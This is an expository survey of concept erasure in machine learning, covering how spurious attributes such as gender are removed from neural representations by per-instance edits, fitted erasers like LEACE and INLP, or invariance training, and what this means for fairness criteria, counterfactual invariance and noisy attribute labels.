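# Removing a Spurious Attribute from Learned Representations: Editing Each Input or Training for Invariance

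## The problem and the two ways of tackling it

Neural networks convert each input, such as a text or an image, into a vector of numbers and compute their predictions from that vector. The vector is called the input's representation, written X. When a network is trained for one task, X usually also contains information about many other properties, some of which should not affect the prediction, such as a job applicant's gender or the race of a post's author. A property that somebody wants to remove from the representation is called an attribute, written Z. Many papers call it a concept and call its removal concept erasure.

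The usual motive is fairness, but attributes are also removed to protect privacy or to study a model. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images and do not want recipients to learn which patients had a chest tube. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, also use removal as an experiment, taking grammatical categories out of a language model's vectors and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

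### Biographies, professions and gender

Most methods in this field have been tested on predicting a person's profession from a short online biography. The profession is the task label, written Y, and gender is the attribute. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The dataset has 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The largest group is professors, with 118,400 biographies, and the smallest is rappers, with 1,406. The opening sentence of each biography supplies Y, and the model receives only the rest.

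The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. People usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person, so the pronouns are probably their own choice, but nobody confirmed this. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that using two categories leaves out people who fit neither.

Gender and profession are correlated in these data. For example, women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A classifier trained only for accuracy can therefore use any information about gender in X to improve its predictions.

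Researchers test for such traces by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts Z from X. The probe's accuracy means little on its own, so they subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common value of Z and call the difference leakage. If 55% of the biographies were about men and a probe predicted gender correctly for 90% of all the biographies, the leakage would be 35 percentage points.

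Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, explain why this number matters. They divide a model into an encoder, which computes X, and a classifier, which makes a prediction from X alone. If no probe can recover Z from X, the prediction therefore cannot depend on Z. The converse does not hold, because a model may encode gender without using it.

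Leakage occurs even when the task gives no reason for it. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data evenly balanced for both sentiment and the author's race (inferred from dialect and location). A probe recovered race with 64.5% accuracy, a leakage of 14.5 points above chance. When they skewed the training data so that race correlated with sentiment, leakage rose to 23.5 points.

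They tested the probe on balanced data in both cases. The balancing matters because, without it, a probe could guess that a surgeon is probably a man even from a representation that encoded only profession. He et al. call this inference imputation, and distinguish it from what can be inferred about Z from X among people with the same task label.

### Why deleting "he" and "she" does not suffice

Gender (Z) predicts profession (Y) in the training data. Calling gender spurious adds the judgement that a profession classifier should not use this correlation, because two people with the same career should get the same prediction.

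De-Arteaga and colleagues tested for such exploitation by removing first names, swapping pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, and changing nothing else. The predicted profession changed for 5.5% of biographies with a classifier that used a simple list of the words present, 12.2% with one that used averaged word vectors, and 4.6% with a recurrent neural network. Some of the errors closely followed stereotypes. The word-list classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had first labelled 14.7% of them as models.

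De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of deleting the first name and eleven pronouns and titles from every biography, which they call scrubbing. This barely changed overall accuracy and reduced the differences in treatment between men and women. But on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, a classifier could still predict gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% of the time using the word list and 68.2% using the recurrent network. Chance was 50%, and occupation can't explain the result because each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.

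The remaining gender signal comes from ordinary vocabulary. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the words that most strongly indicated gender, and the profession network trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight than the one trained with pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete every word that correlates with gender, because so many do to some degree. Some of those words may also carry legitimate information, since men and women can have different specialisms within one occupation.

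The same problem arises in tabular data. Edwards and Storkey note in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) that dropping a dataset's gender column achieves little when other columns depend on gender. Removing the attribute therefore requires changing the whole representation or the training that produces it.

### Editing each input, or enforcing independence

A per-instance intervention changes a single input, or its representation, according to that input's own attribute value. For a biography, this can mean swapping the pronouns before the encoder runs, or shifting the encoder's output vector by an amount that depends on whether the subject is a woman or a man. Many such edits are meant to achieve counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction for each person stays the same when only the attribute changes.

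Distribution-wide invariance training adds a penalty to the training objective instead of editing individual inputs. The penalty grows with the statistical dependence between Z and the representations or predictions, measured over the whole dataset. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce this penalty, ideally until the representations of men and women have the same distribution.

A classifier can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. It might label 5% of men and 5% of women as surgeons, which satisfies independence, and still change its label for particular people when someone swaps their pronouns. Another classifier might make no use of gender and still label a larger share of men as surgeons, because a larger share of the men in the data are surgeons.

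A fitted eraser falls between editing each input and training for invariance. It is a single transformation, learned once from labelled representations and then applied to new ones without their labels. It modifies the encoder's output and leaves the encoder unchanged, but it is designed to give the whole distribution of representations a particular property. For LEACE, that property is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of Z does better than a constant guess.

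Belrose and colleagues also derive Oracle LEACE, which uses each input's true label. Like LEACE, it reduces the covariance between X and Z to zero, but it changes the vectors less than LEACE, which works without labels at deployment.

| Approach | Attribute labels to fit the edit | Attribute labels to train the model | Attribute labels at deployment | Encoder's weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
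| Per-instance intervention | Usually | No | Yes, or a predicted value | No |
| Fitted eraser | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distribution-wide invariance training | No separate fitting step | Yes | No | Yes |

Every method in the table needs labels. He and colleagues point out that fitting any eraser takes a sample with known Z. They contrast this with post-hoc orthogonalization, a per-instance method that subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the attribute explains. This method needs Z for every vector that the hospital releases. That requirement is hard to meet in hiring, where a firm may have gender labels for a research sample but not for the next applicant.

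The rows of the table also overlap. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) fits a separate mapping for each attribute value, but uses a classifier that predicts Z to choose the mapping for a new input. It can therefore edit each input without true labels at deployment, but the edit is wrong wherever the classifier errs. Per-instance edits can also be used in training. Saillenfest trains a profession classifier on representations together with their edited, opposite-gender counterparts, and new inputs then need no label at all.

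### Measuring the harm

Leakage describes the representation. Two further measures describe what happens to people, and an invented example with 1,000 biographies shows how they work.

| Group | Biographies | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Female surgeons | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Male nurses | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| Female nurses | 450 | 432 | 96% |

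Overall accuracy is 92.6%, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task label and attribute value, is 60%. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, interpret low worst-group accuracy as a sign that the model relies on the correlation between Y and Z, since relying on it leads to errors for people who don't fit the pattern. Low worst-group accuracy can also mean that one profession is hard to recognise, whatever the person's gender.

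The true-positive-rate gap for a profession is the women's true-positive rate minus the men's. For a profession y and a gender z, the true-positive rate is P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y), where Ŷ is the predicted profession. This is the share of people of that gender and profession whom the classifier labels correctly. In the example, the gap is −36 points for surgeons and +32 for nurses. These would nearly cancel in a plain average, giving −2 points, so papers usually report the root mean square over professions. Here that is √((0.36² + 0.32²)/2), or about 0.34.

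The real figures for surgeons show a milder effect in the same direction. The word-list classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues, with pronouns included, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would start from a pool more male than the profession. Across all 28 occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.85, and scrubbing reduced it only to 0.74.

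A small gap is not a success if the classifier has become inaccurate for everyone. In Saillenfest's comparison on Bias in Bios, an earlier nonlinear eraser called KRaM cut the root-mean-square gap from 0.164 to 0.056, but profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.2%. MUtE left a larger gap of 0.091 but kept accuracy at 70.2%.

The result also depends on whether the classifier is refitted after the edit. Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. The starting gaps in these two papers differ even though both use vectors from the language model BERT, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

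### From a gender direction to closed-form erasure

The two lines of work began at about the same time. In 2015, Edwards and Storkey trained an encoder against an adversary, a second network that predicts the attribute from the representation, an idea they took from research on adapting models to new kinds of data. A year later Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", found the main direction in which their vectors differ, and removed it from words that ought to be gender-neutral. But Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that a probe, a newly trained classifier, could recover race with 56.0% accuracy from an encoder whose adversary had dropped to 49.0%, and in 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that the 2016 method had left part of the gender bias in place. Many researchers then adopted the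 narrower aim of defeating only linear predictors. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the repetition by optimising a projection against a linear predictor. LEACE followed in 2023 with a formula that needs no iterative training and ran about a hundred times faster in the paper's experiments. Recent work mostly concerns what else erasure destroys. Holstege and colleagues preserve the covariance between the representation and the task label, and He and colleagues equalise the attribute groups' average vectors within each task label instead of over the whole population.

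## Choosing what removal has to achieve

"Removing gender" from a representation can refer to at least four conditions, and a method that meets one may fail another. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of", f is the classifier, and X(z) is the representation the network would have computed for the same person if the attribute had taken the value z.

| Goal | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness | Cov(X, Z) = 0 | Men and women have the same average representation |
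| Full independence | X ⊥ Z | Men's and women's representations have the same distribution |
| Independence given the task label | X ⊥ Z ∣ Y | Within each profession, men's and women's representations have the same distribution |
| Counterfactual invariance | f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z, z′ | Each person's prediction stays the same when only gender changes |

The order is only roughly from weakest to strongest. Full independence implies linear guardedness, but independence given the task label doesn't imply full independence and often conflicts with it.

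### From equal averages to equal distributions

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness, zero covariance and equal group averages are equivalent. The covariance between a coordinate Xᵢ and an indicator for group j equals P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]), which is zero only when the group's average matches the overall average. Equal averages imply guardedness because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each person's vector with their group's average can't increase a linear predictor's expected loss when the loss is convex. If the groups share one average, everyone then has the same vector, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

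Two groups can have the same average representation and still differ greatly. Suppose the representation is a single number, with half of the men at +1, half at −1 and all of the women at 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss can't get a lower loss than a constant prediction. But squaring the number reveals everyone's gender. Even the rule "man if above 0.5" is right for 75% of people when the groups are equally large. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy isn't one.

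If a representation X is fully independent of Z (X ⊥ Z), then everything computed from X is also independent of Z, including the prediction f(X). Fairness researchers call f(X) ⊥ Z demographic parity. It requires the classifier to label the same share of men and women as surgeons.

Independence given the task label leads to a different fairness criterion, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, called equalised odds. The classifier must, for example, recognise male and female surgeons at the same rate, so the true-positive-rate gap is zero. Within each profession, it must also make mistakes at the same rate for men and women.

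The two criteria conflict whenever profession and gender are correlated. In the earlier invented example, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, but it labels 90% of the men and 10% of the women as surgeons. For any classifier with equalised odds, the difference between the shares of men and women labelled as surgeons is (0.9 − 0.1) × (P(Ŷ = surgeon | Y = surgeon) − P(Ŷ = surgeon | Y = nurse)). This difference is zero only if the classifier is equally likely to label a nurse and a surgeon as a surgeon, which makes it useless.

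### How the causal structure determines the right independence

Counterfactual invariance offers a way to choose between these criteria. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) with probability one. Nobody can observe both X(z) and X(z′) for the same person, so they looked for a consequence of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data. They found that this consequence depends on how the data arose.

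In one of their two main examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review. The reviewer has an opinion and then writes text to explain it, so the label causes the text, which they call the anti-causal direction. The attribute is the film's genre, and a stress test might replace "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" to see whether the predicted rating changes.

In their other example, a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so here the text causes the label. The attribute is the review's sentiment, and the stress test might change "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!".

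The theorem also depends on why Y and Z are correlated. They may share a cause (confounding). For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also give more helpful votes. Or the correlation may come from how the data was collected (selection). For example, a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews might include only excellent horror films but romantic comedies of every quality.

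| How the data arose | What every invariant predictor satisfies | Fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) ⊥ Z ∣ Y | Equalised odds |
| The text causes the label, with no selection (confounding allowed) | f(X) ⊥ Z | Demographic parity |
| The text causes the label, with no confounding (selection allowed) and a purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z ∣ Y | Equalised odds |

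"Purely spurious" means that once we know Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y.

The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor can use only the part of X that Z doesn't affect. The next step is to determine when this part correlates with Z. If the label causes the text, this part and Z are correlated only through the label, so the correlation disappears among people with the same label.

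If the text causes the label and the label is confounded with Z, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect is already independent of Z. Comparing only examples with the same label would create a correlation between them. For instance, a badly written review with many helpful votes is probably about a book, and so is probably upbeat. Selection instead correlates Z with the causes of the label, and comparing examples with the same label removes that correlation.

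People usually have a profession before they write a biography about it, so the label causes the text. The theorem then points to equalised odds, the criterion behind the true-positive-rate gap. A method that enforced demographic parity instead would impose a condition that invariance doesn't require. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition can throw away useful information or fail to encourage invariance.

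Equalised odds also helps in practice when the correlation between Y and Z changes after training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing models under such changes, uses the theorem to show this. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the overall rate of each prediction is the sum over professions of P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) × P(Y = y), which does not contain P(Y | Z). A firm whose applicants include more female surgeons than the training data should therefore see the same accuracy, provided the mix of professions is the same.

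Veitch and colleagues equate their own definition with counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced four years earlier. The earlier definition compares a person's prediction in the actual world with the one they would have received in another demographic group:

P(Ŷ_{Z←z}(U) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ_{Z←z′}(U) = y | X = x, Z = z)

Here X is the person's other recorded data, and U is the set of unobserved background factors. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst infers U from what is known about the person, sets Z to z′ in the causal model, and calculates the new prediction. This requires a full causal model, whereas the independence conditions can be checked on a labelled dataset.

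### Independence without invariance

The converse of the theorem is false, because a predictor can satisfy the right independence and still change its output when gender changes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a minimal example. Let Z be 0 for men and 1 for women, let U be a fair coin toss (0 or 1), and let the prediction be Z XOR U, which is "yes" when Z and U differ and "no" when they match.

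| Gender (Z) | Coin (U) | Prediction | Prediction if gender changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (0) | 0 | No | Yes |
| Man (0) | 1 | Yes | No |
| Woman (1) | 0 | Yes | No |
| Woman (1) | 1 | No | Yes |

Half of the men and half of the women get a "yes", so the prediction is independent of gender. This also holds within each profession, because the coin flip doesn't depend on profession. But if the coin result is held fixed, changing a person's gender always flips their prediction.

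To see how far this can go in general, Fawkes and Evans sort people by how the prediction responds to Z, here gender. Some people would get a "yes" as either gender, some a "no" as either, some a "yes" only as a woman, and some a "yes" only as a man. The data show how many men and women get a "yes", but not which type each person is.

Suppose both genders get a "yes" at the same rate q. Then the group that would get a "yes" only as women must be the same size as the group that would get it only as men. Each group's share of the population can be anything from 0 to the smaller of q and 1 − q, so the share of predictions that would flip if gender were changed can be anything from 0 to twice that upper limit.

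When q is one half, as in the XOR example, the share of predictions that flip can be anything from 0% to 100%. If a classifier labels 5% of each gender as surgeons, the share can be at most 10%, and at that maximum everyone labelled a surgeon would lose the label if their gender were changed. This cap comes from the low rate of "yes" predictions. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone, no matter how many a predictor satisfies, do not limit how often a yes-or-no prediction flips.

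This result bears on a dispute about fairness criteria. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that their proof treats a variable constructed from the data as if it were a real cause.

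Silva's counterexample standardises each person's score within their own group, Ŷ = (X − μ_Z)/σ_Z, where μ_Z and σ_Z are the group's mean and standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, Ŷ has the same distribution in each, so it satisfies demographic parity. Suppose a woman scores higher than 90% of women. Her prediction would stay the same if, as a man, she would have scored higher than 90% of men, but she might have ranked differently. Whether predictions change depends on the correlation between the score a person has and the score they would have had in the other group. No dataset can reveal that correlation, because only one of the two scores ever exists for each person.

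Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find a closer link by also assuming faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel out exactly. They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity when the recorded label contains errors that depend on the attribute, for example because the police record more of one group's crimes. It is equivalent to equalised odds when inclusion in the data depends on the label and the attribute, and to calibration when inclusion depends on the predictors and the attribute. Calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X), means that a given prediction is equally reliable for each group.

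They also checked the match on census income data with a simulated attribute. With label errors, a counterfactually fair predictor had a demographic parity difference of −0.0005 and an equalised odds difference of 0.0906. When inclusion depended on the label, the demographic parity difference was 0.1321 and the equalised odds difference was −0.0021. These results support the claim that a counterfactually fair predictor meets the matching criterion, but the experiment didn't test whether training a predictor to meet that criterion makes it counterfactually fair.

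That reverse step depends on faithfulness, which the XOR example violates. If the coin were slightly biased, men and women would get a "yes" at different rates, revealing the dependence. Exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by accident, but a penalty on dependence rewards a network for producing it. Silva makes a similar point about an analyst who satisfies demographic parity by building a linear predictor in which the attribute's direct effect cancels its effect through X. The danger may be smaller in practice, since Veitch and colleagues found that training for the matching independence also made predictions less sensitive to swapped words.

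Measurements on real text show that a model can come closer to meeting one kind of goal than the other. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, fine-tuned language models on Bias in Bios and computed two true-positive-rate gaps for each occupation. One compared biographies of men with those of women, and the other compared each biography with a copy whose gender words they had swapped. The swap gap was closer to zero for nearly all occupations. For DJs and pastors, one model's two gaps had opposite signs.

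Chen and colleagues then took a classifier based on a simple list of words and set its weights for explicit gender words to zero. This necessarily eliminated the swap gap for every occupation, but the gap between actual men and women remained for most. In a separate test on toxic comments, they reweighted the training data to balance the groups. This roughly halved the difference in how often the model flagged comments about women and about men, but the difference caused by swapping gender words grew by about 60%.

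### When only a constant prediction is invariant

Independence is too weak a goal, but counterfactual invariance can be too restrictive. Kusner and colleagues showed that a predictor is counterfactually invariant if it uses only variables that Z doesn't affect. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function of the observed variables X is counterfactually invariant only if it ignores everything that Z influences. If gender influences every variable, only constant predictions qualify, such as predicting "professor" for everyone.

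"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. A given function is invariant exactly when the model's probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is nonzero almost everywhere. For any function that uses a variable affected by Z, Fawkes and Evans construct a model in which changing Z changes the output. The equation fails for that model, so it fails for almost all models.

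There are exceptions. In one of their examples, a random number is 0 or 1, and setting Z to 1 adds 2 to it. Z affects the number, but not whether it is even, so a predictor that uses only evenness is invariant. Text would be a similar exception if gender changed only the pronouns, because a classifier could then ignore them and use the rest. But De-Arteaga and colleagues' results on scrubbed biographies show that gender signals extend well beyond pronouns.

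The theorem also concerns predictors that receive only X, whereas a per-instance intervention uses Z as well. The difference matters in Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone, without using race, overcharges them.

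Suppose the preference for red is X = Z + U, where Z is the contribution of race and U is aggressiveness. No useful function of X alone is invariant to race, but X − Z recovers U exactly. In a linear model, an ordinary regression of accidents on both colour and race makes the same correction, so including race makes the prediction fairer. But the subtraction works only if race shifts everyone's preference by the same amount, and Silva showed that no data can confirm this kind of assumption.

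### What "changing only gender" can mean

How much gender influences a classifier's prediction depends on what counts as changing gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues' pronoun swaps show which occupation the classifier would predict if the biography had used the other gender's words, but not what it would predict if the person were the other gender. They consider that second question arguably more interesting, but say that nobody can answer it without also changing every other factor that correlates with gender.

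An invented biography might read, "She studied at a women's college, runs a breast surgery clinic and lives with her husband." Swapping only the pronouns produces a man who attended a women's college. A more thorough edit might also change the college and perhaps the specialism. If the person had been born male, he might never have become a surgeon, and the correct label would then change too.

Invariance becomes harder to achieve as the change becomes broader. If the change covers only a list of gendered words, a classifier achieves invariance by ignoring those words, as Chen and colleagues' zero-weight classifier did, but large gaps between men and women can remain. If the change covers a whole life, gender affects nearly everything in a biography, and by Fawkes and Evans's theorem an invariant classifier can do little more than make constant predictions. The case for equalised odds also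 weakens, because Veitch and colleagues' anti-causal model assumes that Z doesn't cause Y.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley show why this choice matters. In the 1970s, the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. If changing a person's gender would also change where they applied, the department is part of gender's effect. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness that includes this effect implies demographic parity. The overall gap would then count as unfair even if every department treated men and women alike. An analyst who holds the department fixed would conclude from the same figures that admissions were fair.

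Anthis and Veitch raise the same difficulty for race. They imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom an algorithm rates as likely to reoffend, and ask what it would mean for Bob to be White. He might have been born to White parents, or his own parents might have been born to White parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They know of no established answer and don't propose one.

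Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the problem lies in the causal diagram as well as in the choice among scenarios. The diagram treats sex as a separate trait that produces effects such as career choices. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare sex to Catholicism. It makes little sense to measure the effect of Catholicism apart from the Pope, the Mass and the resurrection, because these are part of the religion. Likewise, the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so a modeler can't remove it and assume that "sex" still means the same thing.

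Silva rejects a related argument, that race can't be a cause because it has many components and no single intervention controls them all. Silva thinks researchers can still study the effects of particular aspects of race. This doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because they object to separating the category from its components, and that objection doesn't depend on how hard it is to intervene on the category. Their objection is strongest for questions about a person's whole life. Swapping the pronouns in a biography, by contrast, is well defined whatever sex is, but it tests only how a classifier responds to those words.

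## Obtaining the attribute labels

Editing each input's representation separately requires that input's attribute label, even after deployment, whereas invariance training and fitted erasers need labels only during training or fitting. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applies one such eraser, LEACE, to speech recognition. LEACE's formula uses the labels Z only through their covariance with the representations X, so once a developer has estimated that covariance, LEACE can edit new vectors without labels.

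Testing also requires attribute labels, because measuring leakage or a true-positive-rate gap depends on having Z for a test sample. Goals defined within each task label, such as equalised odds, require both Y and Z for the same people.

### Where labels come from

| Source | What the label records | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person's own answer | Refusal, concealment, outdated answers |
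| Annotation | How the person appears to someone else | Misjudged appearance |
| Pronouns and names | The words in a text or profile | Pseudonyms, names that several groups share |
| A classifier's prediction | A guess from other data | Errors concentrated in particular groups or places |

Self-report is usually the best source, but people may not answer truthfully. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) notes that survey respondents may hide their group for fear of discrimination. The errors can also be one-sided. Patients without a pre-existing condition may readily say so, while some who have one leave the question blank.

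Self-reported data are also scarce. In *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023) used tweets from people who had reported their age and gender in a survey. After dropping closed accounts and invalid locations, they had about 3,000 tweets from 817 people.

Annotation can cover more data, but it takes effort. CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity photos, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male". Delzer and Bender (2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*) consider labelling by hand infeasible for larger datasets.

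Inferring labels from pronouns and names takes less work. On Bias in Bios, labels inferred from a simple list of gendered words matched the dataset's gender labels more than 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the dataset's labels came from similar words. Names alone are less reliable. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) inferred the gender of users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by matching their display names to names given to babies in England and Wales since 1996. Many users were born before then or live elsewhere.

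Classifiers can guess an attribute that is missing from the text. For example, insurers and regulators in the United States may infer race from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that one such method's errors correlate strongly with a ZIP code's racial composition and socioeconomic status.

Many attributes have more than two values, so researchers must choose which values to include and how to group them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues kept only the five most common countries in each Stack Exchange community, so their country results leave out everyone else. Shao, Ziser and Cohen split age into three bands and combined it with gender, making six groups. Finer categories leave fewer people in each group. They also require removing more from the representation, because equalising the averages of k groups can mean removing up to k − 1 directions.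 Labelling gender from lists of male and female names gives non-binary people a wrong label or none.

### How random errors shrink a measured difference

Suppose half of the people are men and each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the person's gender or representation. Let μ_M and μ_W be the average representations of men and women. The people recorded as men are then a mixture of men and women, and so are those recorded as women:

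- average of recorded men = (1 − e)μ_M + eμ_W
- average of recorded women = eμ_M + (1 − e)μ_W
- difference = (1 − 2e)(μ_M − μ_W)

If one coordinate averages 3 for men and 1 for women, and 10% of labels are wrong, the recorded averages are 2.8 and 1.2. The measured difference is 1.6 instead of 2, and it would be 0 if half the labels were wrong.

Lamy and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the factor is 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of wrongly labelled people in the two recorded groups. The same error rate shrinks the difference more when one group is small. If 10 of 100 surgeons are women and 10% of each sex are mislabelled, the 18 people recorded as women include 9 men, and the 82 recorded as men include 1 woman. The factor is then 1 − 9/18 − 1/82, or about 0.49, so the errors remove more than half of the difference.

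The formula also applies to gaps in predictions. With balanced groups and 10% errors in the attribute labels, an auditor who measures a 4-point gap should infer a true gap of 5 points. Lamy and colleagues use this to correct training, so a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points limits the measured gap to 4 points.

Random label errors shrink the measured difference but don't change its direction, so a linear eraser that reduces it to zero also reduces the true difference to zero, unless e is exactly one half. However, the smaller difference takes more data to estimate.

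### Errors that depend on the input

A classifier's mistakes are rarely random in this sense, because they depend on the same features as the representation. An invented example with four equally common types of biography shows the danger.

| Type | Share who are women | Guessed gender | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Woman | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | Woman | No |
| 3 | 40% | Man | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | Man | No |

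Half of the guessed women and half of the guessed men get a "yes", so the measured gap is zero. But 65% of the actual women get a "yes", compared with 35% of the actual men. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that demographic parity for the most likely value of the attribute does not guarantee parity for the true value, even when the guess is the best possible. Errors in the guesses can also exaggerate a gap, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes in a survey of such methods.

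Delzer and Bender ran several correction methods on image classifiers, first with true attribute labels and then with labels they inferred using SpRAy, a tool that helps people group images by which pixels most influenced the classifier. Most of their datasets had 1,000 training and validation images, with 10 in each of the rarest groups. SpRAy's labels were almost perfect when the attribute was background brightness. When it was watermark opacity, only 20% of the images in one inferred group belonged there. For gender in celebrity photos, SpRAy produced no usable labels and often grouped the photos by background colour instead.

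One of the methods, P-ClArC, projects away the attribute's direction, much as a linear eraser does. On tissue images from different hospitals, it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 65.3% with true labels but lowered it to 32.2% with inferred ones. Label errors may not explain the whole difference, because on one version of the brightness images, worst-group accuracy also fell from 63.0% to 32.2% even though at least 98% of the inferred labels in every group were correct. Delzer and Bender chose settings on validation data with only two images from each rare group, so chance probably played a large part.

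### AMSAL: guessing the labels from the representations

Shao, Ziser and Cohen consider a developer who knows roughly what share of people has each attribute value, but not who has which. Their algorithm, AMSAL (assignment-maximization spectral attribute removal), looks for the most plausible matching:

1. Assign each representation an attribute value at random.
2. Compute the covariance between the representations and the assigned values, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they vary together most.
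3. Project both onto these directions and reassign the values so that the matches fit as closely as possible. The number of people with each value must stay within 20–30% of its known share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, from three random starts, and keep the best-fitting result.
5. Remove from every representation the directions that vary most with the final assignment.

Removal happens only once, at the end, and a developer can also use the guessed labels with another eraser, such as INLP. The justification is that, in a large sample, the correct matching very probably produces more covariance than a random one, though some wrong matching could produce even more.

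Shao and colleagues fitted the erasers on 30,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. The table shows their results with INLP, for vectors from BERT and FastText, an older word-vector method.

| Vectors | Labels | Labels correct | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No erasure | – | 79% | 0.20 |
| BERT | True | 100% | 68% | 0.08 |
| BERT | Guessed | 85% | 67% | 0.09 |
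| FastText | No erasure | – | 77% | 0.20 |
| FastText | True | 100% | 74% | 0.09 |
| FastText | Guessed | About 55% | 73% | 0.21 |

INLP did almost as well with 85% of labels correct as with true labels. When only 55% were correct, barely better than chance, it lost accuracy and slightly widened the gap. AMSAL's own removal step made little difference on BERT, where the gap fell only to 0.18 with either true or guessed labels.

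The alternating procedure contributed little to the BERT result. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, assigned every label correctly because BERT's representations of these biographies form two clusters by gender. AMSAL had a clearer advantage on the tweets with both age and gender. It reduced the already small gaps in sentiment errors, from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender and from 0.031 to 0.026 for age, while the average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.745 to 0.754.

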